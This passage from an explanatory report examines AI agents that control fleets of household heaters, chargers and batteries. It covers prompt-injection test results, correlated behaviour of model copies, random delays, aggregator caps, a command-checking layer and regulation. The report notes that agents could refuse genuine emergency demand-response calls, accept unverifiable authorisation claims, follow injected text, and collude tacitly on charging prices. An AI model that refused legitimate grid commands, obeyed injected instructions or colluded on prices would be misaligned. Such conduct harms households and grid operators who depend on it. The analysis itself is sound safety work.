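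| Coding, stronger adaptive attacker | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Operating a computer through its screen, adaptive attacker | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Using a web browser, attacks developed against an older model | 2.6% | 0% |

In the browser test, the safeguards also included software that can block the model's actions.

The 56.9% is less alarming than it looks because the attacker had trained on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, which real attackers rarely get. All of the successful attacks were on the older model that answers when a filter intervenes. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. For an aggregator, the right thing to test is therefore the whole service, including any model it may fall back on.

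These tests show that models sometimes follow injected text, and that how often they do so depends heavily on the attacker, the task and the safeguards. None of the tests involved heaters, chargers or batteries, so their failure rates can't be applied to an agent that controls a fleet of such devices.

### Valid commands that are still unsafe

An agent that resisted every prompt injection could still send a harmful command. Software tools check a command's format, such as whether the device exists and whether the setting is within its range. A command to charge 1,000 cars at 7 kilowatts each passes that check at any hour, but it may be harmless at midday and overload a local line in the early evening.

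People make the same kind of mistake, as when someone wrongly opened a switch near Stockholm in 2023. A household agent is less able than a control-room operator to avoid such errors because it normally has no information about the lines outside the house.

Rafy compared ways of stopping these commands on a simulated 14-node grid. In 500 simulated attack trials, a random program proposed 421 unsafe actions. A format check let all of them through, and a filter that looked for suspicious text let through 210. Software that first calculated each action's effect on the grid blocked all 421, typically in less than a millisecond.

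Rafy had set the program to choose an unsafe action 84% of the time, so the 421 unsafe actions don't show how often a language model would choose one. The perfect score should also be read with caution, because the same grid model was used to label actions as unsafe and to select which ones to block. When the real demand at each node differed from the measurements by up to 20%, the check allowed 5.6% of unsafe actions. When the real lines could carry 20% less than in the model, it allowed 30%. Checking a command's physical effect is much better than checking its format, but it depends on an accurate model of the grid.

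### What the speed of a language model rules out

In the earlier invented example, the loss of one gigawatt would lower the grid's frequency from 50 to 49 Hz in six seconds if nothing responded. A language model that needed 1,500 tokens (word fragments) to assess the situation and choose a command would take 15 seconds at 100 tokens per second.

Models are getting faster. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports output up to 30% faster than the previous version's, and a fast mode that speeds up generation by up to 2.5 times. In the example, the first would cut the time to about 11.5 seconds and the second to about 6. Even at 6 seconds, the model would finish only as the frequency reached 49 Hz, and its command would still have to reach the devices. Many tasks also take several rounds of reading and acting. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez allowed their agents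 up to 30 steps and 600 seconds.

This argument is based on arithmetic, because nobody has published a test of how a language model responds to falling frequency on a real grid. It applies only to models that reason at length. A language model that writes only a few words can answer sooner, and a small model trained for one control task can react in milliseconds.

For now, a language model will influence the first seconds of a disturbance mainly through what it set up earlier, such as the hour when chargers start, the temperature at which heaters switch on, or an automation that reacts to a price. The devices then follow these instructions at the speed of ordinary software, as the German inverters did with their 50.2 Hz limit.

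An agent that decides slowly can still cause a disturbance by changing load suddenly. It might take ten minutes to decide that 10,000 chargers should start, and the chargers could then all start within seconds. Slow decisions do limit how well an agent can react to a disturbance. But if it writes tomorrow's schedule this evening, a person or a separate program has hours to check it.

SCADA has a similar limit. Control-room staff can't respond within a second either, which is why a grid's first defences are automatic.

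### What stays the same

The formula for the initial change in frequency does not depend on who sent the command. If 500 megawatts of heaters switch on, the effect is the same whether the command came from a language model, a timer or an intruder with an employee's password, provided the heaters are in the same places and start equally quickly. The physics in the grid simulations described earlier therefore applies unchanged to AI-controlled fleets.

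Conventional fleets have many of the same weak points. Their devices may depend on one company's cloud platform, and a few employees may have passwords that give access to all of them. A faulty software update can affect thousands of thermostats that contain no AI. An intruder who takes over an aggregator's account can send commands directly, without having to deceive an agent. Replacing a fixed scheduling program with an agent would leave all these weak points in place and add the agent itself as another one to protect.

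Permissions matter equally for AI agents and SCADA-controlled loads. If an agent can only change one house's heating by two degrees, a successful prompt injection can do no more than that through the agent. Agents that run on the same model may behave alike, but so may conventional devices with the same factory setting.

False readings and deceptive messages can mislead people too. During the German incident, an agent with access to wind forecasts might have noticed that the reading for the flow to Austria stayed at exactly 723 megawatts while wind output collapsed. Or, like TenneT's staff, it might have compared two copies of the frozen reading and accepted it because the copies matched.

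That possibility is the best argument that agents could make load control safer. A conventional switch carries out any valid command, whereas an agent might question an order to turn off the heating in every home on the coldest night of the year. Some evidence suggests that models can refuse harmful requests. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model behind Fable 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious coding requests and completed 98.4% of permitted ones. When operating a computer, it refused about 86% of malicious tasks.

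Those requests involved tasks such as writing malicious software, which are easier to recognise as harmful than a dangerous change to a heating schedule. The model was also more likely than Claude Opus 5, another recent Anthropic model, to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. Nobody appears to have measured how often an agent would notice a dangerous but routine-looking load command. A conventional program can block some of these commands with a fixed limit that a persuasive message can't change, but the limit catches only the problems its designer foresaw.

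Refusing unusual commands is also risky, because real emergencies can produce them. If an agent had treated PJM's call for demand response near Baltimore in 2025 as suspicious, it would not have reduced load when the grid needed it to.

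## Would many AI agents on one grid act alike?

If one household's agent refused a genuine call to cut demand, the grid would lose a few kilowatts of load reduction. The refusal would matter only if thousands of agents refused at the same time. At least five shared causes could lead them to do so, and most already exist in conventional fleets.

| Shared cause | Does it exist in conventional fleets? | What AI agents would change |
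|---|---|---|
| The same model | In part. Many devices run the same control program. | Products from rival companies may run on one model, or on similar ones. |
| The same default instructions | Yes. Devices leave the factory with identical settings. | The default may be a sentence that the model has to interpret. |
| The same prices or alerts | Yes. | Agents can also react to ordinary text, such as a storm warning. |
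| The same update | Yes. Manufacturers update devices remotely. | A model's developer could change how many companies' products behave. |
| Messages between agents | Rarely. Most devices only take commands from a platform. | Agents could share plans, bargain, or pass on each other's mistakes. |

Inverters and data centres with similar settings have already acted together without any AI. How much language models would add to this effect is still an open question.

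### Copies of one model

de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation of Planning Strategies for LLM Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked five language models how they would organise a request for households to use less electricity. The models could fix a plan at the start, revise it step by step, divide the work by area, or compare several candidate schedules. Each model saw the same 20 situations three times.

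Llama and Gemma chose the same method all 60 times, however stressed the local network was. DeepSeek chose one method 58 times. MiniMax and GLM used all four methods. MiniMax chose the two more elaborate ones in 73% of cases when the network was under stress and 22% when it wasn't. Copies of one model can therefore behave almost identically, while different models may not. The study doesn't show that copies would also switch devices at the same moment, because two agents using the same planning method can still pick different hours for different households.

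Using several models may add less variety than a fleet's owner expects. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

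Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

These percentages can't be used in the earlier formula for correlated loads, because agreement on exam mistakes is not a correlation between chargers' loads. But the formula does show that even a weak correlation removes most of the smoothing a large fleet would otherwise provide.

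The link with accuracy may matter more as models improve. In the household outage experiment described earlier, one agent recommended charging the car and then failed to do it. Failures like that keep agents from acting together. If better models all understood the warning and had working access to a charger, more cars would probably start charging at the same time.

### Instructions and updates

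A shared instruction can also shift the choices of every copy of a model in the same direction. De Curtò and de Zarzà ran Llama on a simulated local network with 40 households. When the model chose its own method, it revised its plan step by step in all five runs. When the researchers gave it a preliminary score for each method and let it adjust the scores slightly, the system switched to dividing the work by area in all five runs.

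This was the worst of the four methods. The researchers' average penalty score, which adds up overloads, low voltage and unnecessary cuts in demand, rose from 2,012 to 2,388. The best method scored 1,277. Five runs of one model on an invented network are weak evidence about real fleets, but they show how a default that looks helpful can make every copy perform worse.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect many agents to run on a few similar models, because few developers can afford to build the most capable ones. These agents would then share weaknesses, and a developer's update might accidentally connect or disconnect a vast number of them. This argument is based on how the industry is organised. Nobody appears to have measured how a model update affects a fleet of electrical loads.

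An update to a conventional charger changes a setting that the aggregator can look up. A new version of a language model might instead respond differently to the same instruction. For example, if the instruction is to keep the car ready for emergencies, the old version might keep the battery half full while the new one charges it to 90%. With 60-kilowatt-hour batteries, 1,000 cars would then need up to 24 megawatt-hours more, and they might all start charging on the night of the update.

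### Prices respond to demand, but warnings don't

The largest body of evidence is on shared prices, and nearly all of it comes from conventional software. *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of how price-responsive car charging affects local networks. Almost all found that cars charge at the same time, in the cheapest hours, and create a new peak. But 34 of the 38 simulations fixed prices in advance, so the price stayed low no matter how many cars responded.

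Hirth simulated 100 German households, half of which had a car that charged and discharged according to the electricity price. The local peak rose by 260% when the cars' demand did not affect prices, but by only 5% when it affected the national price. Both figures allow for the extra electricity that the cars used.

The difference arises because cars that charge in the cheapest hour raise its price until the hours around it are just as cheap. The smaller price gaps also make it less profitable to buy and resell power. Each car's charging then depends more on when its owner drives and how much solar power the house produces.

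This protection is weaker where electric cars are concentrated in a few neighbourhoods, because the national price barely responds to them. When the national fleet was a quarter as large but half the simulated households still had electric cars, the local peak rose by about three quarters. The model also assumes that electricity retailers correctly predict how their customers will respond, and Hirth notes anecdotal evidence that today's retailers don't. Five of the six field studies in the review found a new peak. Prices that respond late can also swing back and forth, as in the price loops described earlier.

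Some agents might amplify price movements. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a scenario in which trading agents read energy news. A favourable forecast leads a few to buy, the price rises, and other agents buy because it is rising. The trade press then reports the rise, which attracts more buyers. Agents that sell when prices look too high would dampen the cycle. The researchers reasoned through this scenario but did not test it on an electricity market.

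Unlike a price that rises with demand, a storm warning stays the same after 10,000 cars have started charging, so an agent that sees only the warning and its own household has no reason to wait.

### An illustration: 1,000 cars and an outage warning

Suppose the 1,000 homes on a local network receive a warning that the power may fail in eight hours. Each home has an AI agent, which decides to charge the car for two hours at 7 kilowatts. A choice that is sensible for one home can cause problems when every home makes it.

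| | Cars charging at once | Load | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| All start immediately | 1,000 | 7 megawatts | 2 hours |
| A quarter charge at a time | 250 | 1.75 megawatts | 8 hours |

The cars receive 14 megawatt-hours under both schedules. If the network has 3 megawatts to spare, it can supply the second schedule but not the first. The first might cause protective equipment to cut off the neighbourhood long before the storm arrives, when the cars have barely charged.

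Every agent has still made a reasonable choice for its own household. The storm might come early, and a car in the last group would have received no charge after six hours. One agent waiting for the sake of the others wouldn't help much either, since its car is only a thousandth of the load.

### When the better choice makes everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied a similar problem in hiring. They modelled two firms that choose from the same applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. They proved that each firm can be better off using the algorithm whatever the other does, even when both end up hiring worse people on average than if neither had used it.

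The loss arises when the second firm hires. If both firms use the algorithm, the second must take the next name on the same list, so any errors in the ranking can affect both hires. An independent ranking would have given the second firm a fresh assessment of the candidates. Unlike a common-mode failure, this loss can occur without anything breaking.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that, in a more general version of the model, the total value of the people hired is at least half the best achievable. This holds for any number of firms, as long as each ranking is more likely to put two applicants in the right order than the wrong one.

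The limit is fairly reassuring about hiring, but it doesn't carry over to a grid. A firm that misses its first choice still hires someone, so the loss grows gradually. The local network in the illustration can take 3 megawatts of charging without harm, but a few more could cut off everyone on it.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, tested how language models use a shared energy reserve. Four copies of one model each managed a household that needed 2.75 kilowatt-hours a night from the reserve, or 11 kilowatt-hours in total. The agents could not communicate. They were told to keep their own household supplied for as long as the run lasted, and warned that heavy use could reduce how much the reserve could hold for everyone.

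The reserve refilled each day by

refill = r × S × (1 − S / K)

where S is the energy in the reserve, K is its capacity, and r sets how quickly it recovers. In the hardest version, r was 0.611 and K started at 60 kilowatt-hours. A half-full reserve then regained 9.2 kilowatt-hours a day, the most it could. With only 15 kilowatt-hours left, it regained 6.9. Drawing too much one night therefore left less for later nights.

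The GPT, Gemini and Grok models all preserved the reserve when the refill could cover demand and drew it down when it could not. In the hardest version, their requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times the maximum refill, or about 11 kilowatt-hours. That was the households' whole need, although the agents could have switched off some flexible demand.

Selfishness alone doesn't explain this. The researchers calculated that purely self-interested households would keep the reserve healthy if each round counted for 5% less than the one before, but would run it down about as far as the language models did if each round counted for 10% less. The agents behaved as if they were impatient, which hurt the same households a few rounds later.

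The experiment is good evidence that agents can follow reasonable instructions and still harm the group, including themselves. It is weaker evidence about grid disturbances, because the reserve emptied over days instead of seconds and the experiment did not model power lines. Every run used four copies of one model with identical households, so the experiment can't show whether a mixture would have done better.

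### Messages between agents

Communication might solve such problems. *LLM-Mediated Demand Response Coordination in Smart Microgrids* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, June 2026) simulated 30 households that repeatedly chose whether to cut their demand. The group did best if everyone cut, but each household gained most by leaving it to the others.

When language models made the choices on their own, they chose to cut demand almost every time, whatever the grid's condition. The researchers therefore used a formula to set each household's basic willingness, and used Llama only to adjust it after reading a message from a coordinator. At the end of the run, 33.3% of households cut demand with messages in a set structure, 27.0% with free-form messages and 28.0% with no messages.

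Among 30 households, the gain from structured messages over no messages is between one and two households. Each condition used only one arrangement of the social network, so the difference could be partly chance.

The models' near-automatic agreement matters more for joint behaviour than the final percentages do. Agents that always agree to help would be welcome in a shortage, but an operator that asked for a small reduction might get a very large one, followed by a rebound. The agents in the shared-reserve experiment were told to protect their own supply, and they helped too little. Whether a fleet does too much or too little for the grid may therefore depend heavily on how its instructions are worded.

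Agents can also spread mistakes through the messages they pass on. Hammond and colleagues had a language model rewrite 100 news articles eight times in different styles, then tested whether a model could still answer factual questions from them. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60%. If agents relayed messages in the same way, a warning of a possible outage in one district could become a warning of a certain outage across the city. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so current ones would probably lose less information.

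Agents can coordinate without exchanging messages. Darius and colleagues cite a simulation by Paudel and Das in which learning agents set prices at competing car-charging stations. The simulation measured tacit collusion, in which competitors keep prices high without agreeing to. The agents scored between 0.14 and 0.45 on the index, which Darius and colleagues consider moderate. Such collusion would raise drivers' bills, but it need not make cars charge at the same time.

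### Why agents might not act alike

Real households are less alike than those in the illustration. Some cars will be fully charged when the warning arrives, some will be parked at work, and some owners would rather save money than prepare for an outage. An agent that follows its owner's wishes should reflect these differences.

One AI model can produce varied behaviour, provided that its instructions vary and it follows them. In *Behavioral Generative Agents for Energy Operations*, Chen, Karaduman and Kuang (2025) gave copies of OpenAI's o1-preview three different personalities in a 20-day simulation of a home battery. After a blackout, the intuitive character kept much more energy in reserve, often at a financial loss, while the profit-minded one hardly changed its behaviour. Some other models distinguished the characters less clearly.

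Designers can also tell agents to spread out their demand. In the outage illustration, each agent could start charging at a random time within the first six hours. About a third of the cars would then be charging at the busiest times, using roughly 2.3 of the 3 megawatts available. The agents would not have to exchange messages. An ordinary random-number generator should pick the time, because copies of a language model might often pick the same hour.

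Spreading demand would leave some households less prepared if the storm came early. But in this example, not spreading it causes an overload that leaves nearly all households unprepared.

Deliberate coordination can also help a grid. California's home batteries, for example, supplied power together on hot evenings. In Hirth's simulation, small numbers of price-responsive cars slightly reduced the local peak, because they charged when demand was low and supplied power in the evening. Agents acting together could steady a grid or strain it, depending on whether they have information about the state of the network and goals that take it into account.

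### The experiment nobody has published

No published experiment appears to have let many language-model agents control separate households' loads on a realistic grid model. Existing studies each include part of such a test.

- *One household.* In *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (2025), a language model schedules appliances directly, but only in a single home.
- *A market with physical limits.* *Grounded, Compute-Efficient LLM Policy Agents for Energy-Poverty Equity* (2026) includes a model of a local grid. Its language model only sets the bounds within which simpler learning agents trade, and never operates equipment.
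- *A local network.* The 40-household study by de Curtò and de Zarzà comes closest, because it calculates voltages and power flows. But its language model never sets a household's load. The study also uses one invented network, simplified power-flow equations and households that the researchers did not calibrate to real data.

Evidence is missing on the first question of the three-part test, whether a shared cause would make many agents change their loads at once. Grid models can already estimate how a given change in load would affect a network, but they lack a realistic set of starting times for loads that AI agents control.

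Without touching a real grid, researchers could send the same outage warning to several hundred AI agents with different models, instructions and simulated households, record when each one starts charging, and feed the results into an existing grid model. Until someone does this, predictions that agents would all rush to charge and assurances that their differences would protect the grid both rely on evidence from exams, hiring models and small simulated communities. Researchers would have to repeat the test after each major update, because a new version of a popular model could make agents start charging at closer to the same time.

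## Which safeguards keep a coordinated load change from spreading?

Some safeguards would limit the harm if agents acted alike, and they don't require anyone to predict whether that will happen. Saman Zonouz, a grid security researcher, argues in a Georgia Tech profile that the aim should be a grid that stays safe when an AI system fails, because no AI system will be free of failures.

Safeguards in devices and at aggregators mostly address the first question of the three-part test, by limiting how many devices can change their load at once or how quickly they can do so. Safeguards on the grid address disturbance and spread. If all of these fail, under-frequency load shedding can still stop a fall in frequency, but only by cutting off customers.

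### Limits inside the device

A fixed local limit is a rule that a device enforces itself, whatever command it receives. Britain's rules for home car chargers, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, contain several such limits. A charger must refuse an owner's override that could endanger someone, and it must still be able to charge a car after losing its internet connection. Most chargers also come with default charging hours outside the weekday peaks of 8 to 11 am and 4 to 10 pm, though owners can change the defaults.

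Such limits work equally well against an intruder, a careless employee and an AI agent, provided that none of them can change the limits remotely. But they mostly protect the household. Charging at 7 kilowatts is safe for the house at any hour, so the limit allows it even if 10,000 other chargers start at the same moment.

A local limit can also make devices act together if they all share it, as with the German inverters' 50.2 Hz limit. If every charger's default hours began at 10 pm, when the weekday peak ends, all the cars plugged in since the afternoon would start charging at the same time.

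### Random delays

To prevent this, the British rules also require a randomised delay. Each time a charger is about to start charging or change its power, it waits for a new random time of up to 10 minutes. It must also support delays of up to 30 minutes and allow the maximum delay to be changed remotely.

Suppose 10,000 chargers of 7 kilowatts each are set to start when the electricity price falls at midnight. Without a delay, they add 70 megawatts within seconds. If a delay spreads their starts evenly over ten minutes, about 17 chargers start each second and the load rises by about 0.12 megawatts per second, which gives the grid's reserves ten minutes to respond.

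By 12:10 the load has still reached 70 megawatts. The delay slows the change without making it smaller, so it helps keep the frequency steady but does little for an overloaded local line. In the earlier illustration, 1,000 cars responded to an outage warning on a local network with 3 megawatts to spare. If a delay spread their starts over 10 minutes, they would use up the spare capacity in just over four minutes. Only spreading the charging over several hours kept the load within the limit.

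In simulations of the British grid, Maksud and Lakshminarayana tested two load increases, applying each all at once and in stages. Staging the smaller increase kept the frequency within its normal operating range. Staging the larger one delayed load shedding but did not prevent it, and the frequency eventually settled at the same level as when the load was added all at once. The researchers therefore suggest building delays into smart devices.

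The main drawback of the delay is inconvenience. A house loses little heat in ten minutes, but someone who turns up the heating and sees nothing happen may think the system is broken. The UK government's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025), a consultation on draft rules, proposed extending the delay to heat pumps, storage heaters and home batteries. BEAMA, a manufacturers' trade association, opposes the delay for home heating and wants chargers to use it only where there is a real risk of many acting together.

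Owners can skip the delay when they need to charge immediately. The UK government found that some companies had taken this to mean they could let owners turn the delay off permanently, and the draft rules would allow an override only for a single event.

Ten minutes may also become too short as more people buy electric cars. Energy Innovation Basecamp's *Is randomised delay from smart chargers a long-term solution?*, a problem statement from Britain's network companies, points to Australia's dynamic operating envelopes as an alternative. These are limits on each customer's power that the network operator adjusts to local conditions. They can restrict the size of a load change as well as its speed, but they need current data on the local network.

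### When the power or the connection fails

The British consultation also proposes how devices should behave after a failure. These proposals would start as voluntary good practice, and the government intends to make them binding later.

After a power cut, a device that works with an aggregator would cancel its scheduled commands and wait for new ones. Any device that automatically resumed its earlier load would do so after a random delay. This would prevent a rebound in which nearly all heaters start the moment power returns.

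A device that lost only its communications would keep doing what it was doing. If devices returned to a default setting instead, a failed server could cause a coordinated load change, because thousands of them would lose contact and switch at the same time.

Continuing with the last command also has a weakness, because a device that has just received a harmful command will keep following it, much as the German grid controller kept using its frozen reading. Giving each command an expiry time would limit the harm, as long as the commands didn't all expire together.

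### Caps and separated control at the aggregator

An aggregator can cap the total change in its fleet's load, which a single charger can't do because it has no information about the rest of the fleet. If 100,000 home batteries of 5 kilowatts each switch from full discharge to full charge, the load on the grid changes by 1,000 megawatts, twice the fleet's rated power. A speed cap of 50 megawatts per minute would spread the switch over 20 minutes, which gives staff time to notice a mistake and stop it. A size cap would stop the change automatically at a chosen total.

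The size and speed caps must both apply to the combined effect of recent commands, or a series of small commands could add up to a change that the aggregator would have blocked as a single command. The size cap should also be smaller than the sudden loss that the grid's reserves can cover. The evidence for speed caps is indirect because it comes from simulations of staged load changes, not from tests on working fleets.

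A cap on each company does not prevent a large combined response. If ten aggregators each had a cap of 50 megawatts per minute and all reacted to the same price, the load could still change by 500 megawatts per minute. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026) reports that Britain plans to make aggregators consider how their commands affect the wider grid. It also reports that some respondents to the consultation objected that aggregators may lack information about network conditions.

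Under separated control, the software that chooses a command can't send it to the equipment. Rafy designed TwinGridShield, the command check described earlier, this way. Separate software decides whether to release each command the AI agent proposes. The agent has no passwords or other credentials for the equipment, so a prompt injection can make it propose a harmful command but not carry one out.

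This protection works only if every command to a device passes through the separate software. For example, a home battery may also accept commands from its manufacturer's app. If the agent can use that app, it can bypass the aggregator's caps and checks.

### Fast batteries

If a large load change gets past these limits, the grid needs power quickly, and large batteries can supply it within about a second. In Britain's fast frequency-response services, batteries measure the frequency themselves. They ignore deviations from 50 Hz smaller than 0.015 Hz and respond more strongly as the deviation grows. Batteries that continuously steady the frequency reach full power at a deviation of 0.2 Hz, while those meant for major faults reach it at 0.5 Hz.

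Because the response grows gradually, the batteries don't all switch at one threshold as the German inverters did. They also respond without commands from a central computer, so they can keep working if communications fail.

In Maksud and Lakshminarayana's simulations, triggering load shedding took a load increase about 50% larger when the grid had 500 megawatts of fast batteries. When the batteries were in the same area as the load increase, the frequency fell more slowly and load shedding began later. An operator can't know in advance where a load change will happen, which is a reason to spread batteries across the grid.

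The operator has to pay for batteries to stand ready, and a battery must keep enough charge to respond when the frequency falls. Home batteries in an aggregator's fleet could provide the same service, but if a mistaken command made them all charge at full power, the grid would gain a large load and lose part of its fast reserve at the same time. An operator should therefore avoid buying all of its fast reserve from batteries on one platform.

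### Room to spare on generators and lines

Even when reserves stop the fall in frequency, the extra power may overload some of the lines that carry it. *Protecting the Grid against MAD Attacks* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2019), by the same researchers as *BlackIoT*, presents ways to prevent or clear these overloads to keep the disturbance from spreading.

When demand rises, generators increase their output automatically. If none of them reaches its limit, the share of the increase that generator i supplies is

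share = (1 / Ri) / (1/R1 + 1/R2 + … + 1/Rn)

R is a setting called droop. A generator with a lower droop responds more strongly. If three generators have droops of 1, 1 and 2, a 100-megawatt rise in demand adds 40, 40 and 20 megawatts to their output.

An operator normally chooses the cheapest combination of generators that meets demand without overloading a line. The researchers' SAFE method adds two requirements. Each generator must be able to raise its output by its share of the largest expected increase in load and lower it by its share of the largest expected decrease. In the example, the first generator would have to run at least 40 megawatts below its maximum. Each line must also have room for the largest change in flow that any combination of load changes could cause. If that change is 80 megawatts on a line with a limit of 600, the planned flow can be at most 520.

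The other method, IMMUNE, starts with the ordinary cheapest plan and identifies which lines a load change could overload. It lowers the permitted flow on those lines, recalculates the cheapest plan, and repeats this until no line is at risk. IMMUNE is usually cheaper because it adds margins only where needed and lets some generators reach their limits.

The table gives the extra operating cost on a 39-node model of New England's grid, where the ordinary plan cost $41,264 an hour. Demand at every node could rise or fall by up to the percentage in the first column.

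| Change in demand | Extra cost with SAFE | Extra cost with IMMUNE |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 6% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| 7% | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| 8% | 5.7% | 2.7% |
| 9% | No solution found | 5.3% |

An extra 2.7% is about $1,130 an hour, or nearly $10 million a year if the operator kept the margins in place all the time. Customers would pay this for protection against an event that might never happen. Choosing the right row of the table is also hard, because nobody knows how large a change to expect.

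A cheaper approach is to accept brief overloads, which real lines can often tolerate, and make sure in advance that operators could clear them by changing the generators' output. This is hard to check because there are so many possible load changes. Soltan and colleagues proved that it is enough to check the cases in which demand at each node is at its highest or lowest, but on a 57-node model this still meant more than 4 trillion calculations for each size of load change.

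Researchers tested whether a simple rule, fixed in advance, for dividing output among the generators would clear every overload. If the rule works, the modelled grid is safe, but the grid may also be safe if the rule fails, because operators might find a better response. On a 30-node model, neither SAFE nor IMMUNE could prevent overloads when demand changed by 31%, but the test showed that operators could clear them afterwards.

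These results come from a simplified model that ignores voltage and assumes the grid has enough inertia and reserves to survive the first seconds. The methods would not have prevented a voltage-driven collapse like the one in Spain and Portugal. Within those limits, the methods work whether an attacker, a wrong setting or an AI agent caused the load change.

### Checking a command before releasing it

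TwinGridShield (August 2026) applies a similar idea to an AI agent's individual commands. Each command goes through several steps:

1. The agent proposes one of four actions: changing a generator's output, opening a line, disconnecting some load, or doing nothing.
2. Software checks that the equipment exists and that the numbers are within the permitted range.
3. It applies the command to a computer model of the grid's current state and calculates the resulting power flows.
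4. It releases the command only if the modelled grid stays connected, no line or generator exceeds its limit, and the amount of disconnected load stays within a set budget. Critical customers have a separate budget.
5. If the command fails, nothing changes on the grid. The software lists the limits that the command would have broken and refers the decision to a person.

In the trials described earlier, the software released none of the 421 unsafe commands that a random program proposed, but it checked them with the same grid model that Rafy used to label them unsafe.

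The tests with wrong inputs are more informative. The table shows the percentage of unsafe actions that the software accepted.

| Size of the error | Wrong measurements of load | Line limits lower than in the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

The load errors were random, up to the size shown. Some were too high and others too low, so they partly cancelled out. The errors in the line limits were all in the same direction. An operator could compensate by assuming each line can carry less than its recorded limit. The software blocked no safe actions in these tests, but a stricter version probably would.

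The check does not calculate voltage or simulate what happens after a line fails. It also needs a model of the grid, so for a fleet of chargers the network operator would have to run the check or share its data with the aggregator. None of the tests involved such a fleet.

The software also keeps a log of the grid's state, each command and the reason for each decision. Every entry depends on the one before it, so later tampering is detectable. The log would help investigators reconstruct why the software released a command, but not what the agent had read before proposing it.

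### A thousand acceptable commands

Rafy's software tested one command at a time against one snapshot of the grid, so it can miss the combined effect of many commands. In the outage illustration, the local network has 3 megawatts to spare and each of the 1,000 agents asks to start a 7-kilowatt charger. If the software receives new measurements once a minute and all the requests arrive between two updates, it checks each 7-kilowatt request against the same 3 megawatts and approves all 1,000. The load then rises by 7 megawatts.

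The software could avoid this by treating approved power as already in use. It would then approve 428 cars and tell the others to wait. But if two aggregators each ran this check without sharing their approvals, they could together approve 856 cars, which would draw about 6 megawatts. So the check must cover everyone who uses the same line.

Adding up the megawatts can also miss an overload, because power divides among many routes. In a five-node example by Soltan and colleagues, raising demand at one node increased the flow on one line from about 6.7 to 8.5 units. Raising demand at a second node as well reduced the flow slightly, to 8.3. In another of their examples, the grid could supply two nodes when both were at maximum demand. When one was at its maximum and the other at its minimum, total demand was lower, but no generator settings could avoid an overload. A check therefore has to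 calculate the flows for the whole combination of commands.

A check of the grid's state just after a command to turn off heaters would not detect the later rebound in demand, so the check would also have to simulate the following hours.

### When safeguards conflict

A random delay makes demand response less useful in an emergency. Centrica, the owner of British Gas, warned in 2019 that a 10-minute delay would disrupt cars taking part in demand response. On the Nordic grid, the main reserve for faults has had to deliver half its power within five seconds. With random delays of up to 10 minutes, fewer than 1% of chargers would have responded by then, and half would have responded after five minutes.

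The current British rule turns off the delay while a charger is providing fast demand response. The draft rules would turn it off whenever a device follows an aggregator's instructions, and would also let aggregators change its length. These exceptions keep the fleet useful, but they mean that the delay protects against thousands of chargers reacting separately to a price and not against a wrong command from the company that controls them. Each exception for aggregators makes the grid more dependent on the aggregators' own caps.

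Speed caps cause the same conflict. An aggregator could allow faster changes when they help the grid, such as stopping chargers when the frequency is low, but it can be hard to tell which changes will help. During the Iberian collapse, for example, even load shedding tended to push the already high voltage higher.

Checking commands before release could also block help in an emergency. Suppose a line is overloaded by 2 megawatts and 1,000 agents each offer to stop a 7-kilowatt charger. Together they could clear the overload, but TwinGridShield releases a command only if the grid would be within all its limits afterwards, and stopping a single charger can't achieve that. Checking the offers one at a time, the software would refuse all 1,000 and refer each to a person. Emergencies would need a different rule, such as assessing the offers as a group or releasing any command that reduces an overload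 without causing another.

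## Which rules cover aggregators and AI agents that control loads?

The law requires only some of these safeguards. Britain already requires a random delay for car chargers, but British aggregators will not have to consider how their commands might affect the grid until March 2028. European Union rules mainly require aggregators to protect their computer systems, and US reliability standards barely apply to them.

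None of the three appears to have a law written specifically for AI agents that switch household devices. Rules that do cover an agent apply to the company that runs it or the product that contains it.

| Rule | Who it covers | Size threshold | Main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: load control licence | Companies that command home chargers, heaters and batteries, or contract with their owners | None yet; exemptions below 1, 5, 10 or 35 MW under consideration | Cybersecurity, checks on commands, fair treatment of customers | Decided, not in force |
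| Britain: Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Large load controllers | 300 MW | Secure systems, report incidents | Before Parliament |
| EU: NIS2 Directive | Energy companies, including aggregators | Usually about 50 staff | Manage cyber risks, report incidents | In force through national laws |
| EU: network code on cybersecurity | Energy companies and IT suppliers that national authorities select | Set by an index of impact | Security controls, report attacks | In force, with duties phasing in |
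| EU: Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of connected products | None | Report security flaws, design products securely | Reporting in force; most other duties start in December 2027 |
| EU: network code on demand response | Aggregators and grid operators | Not settled | Rules for selling flexibility | Planned |
| US: NERC reliability standards | Owners, operators and users of the high-voltage grid | Varies; often 100 kilovolts | Reliability and cybersecurity | In force, but not aimed at aggregators |

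### Britain's two tiers

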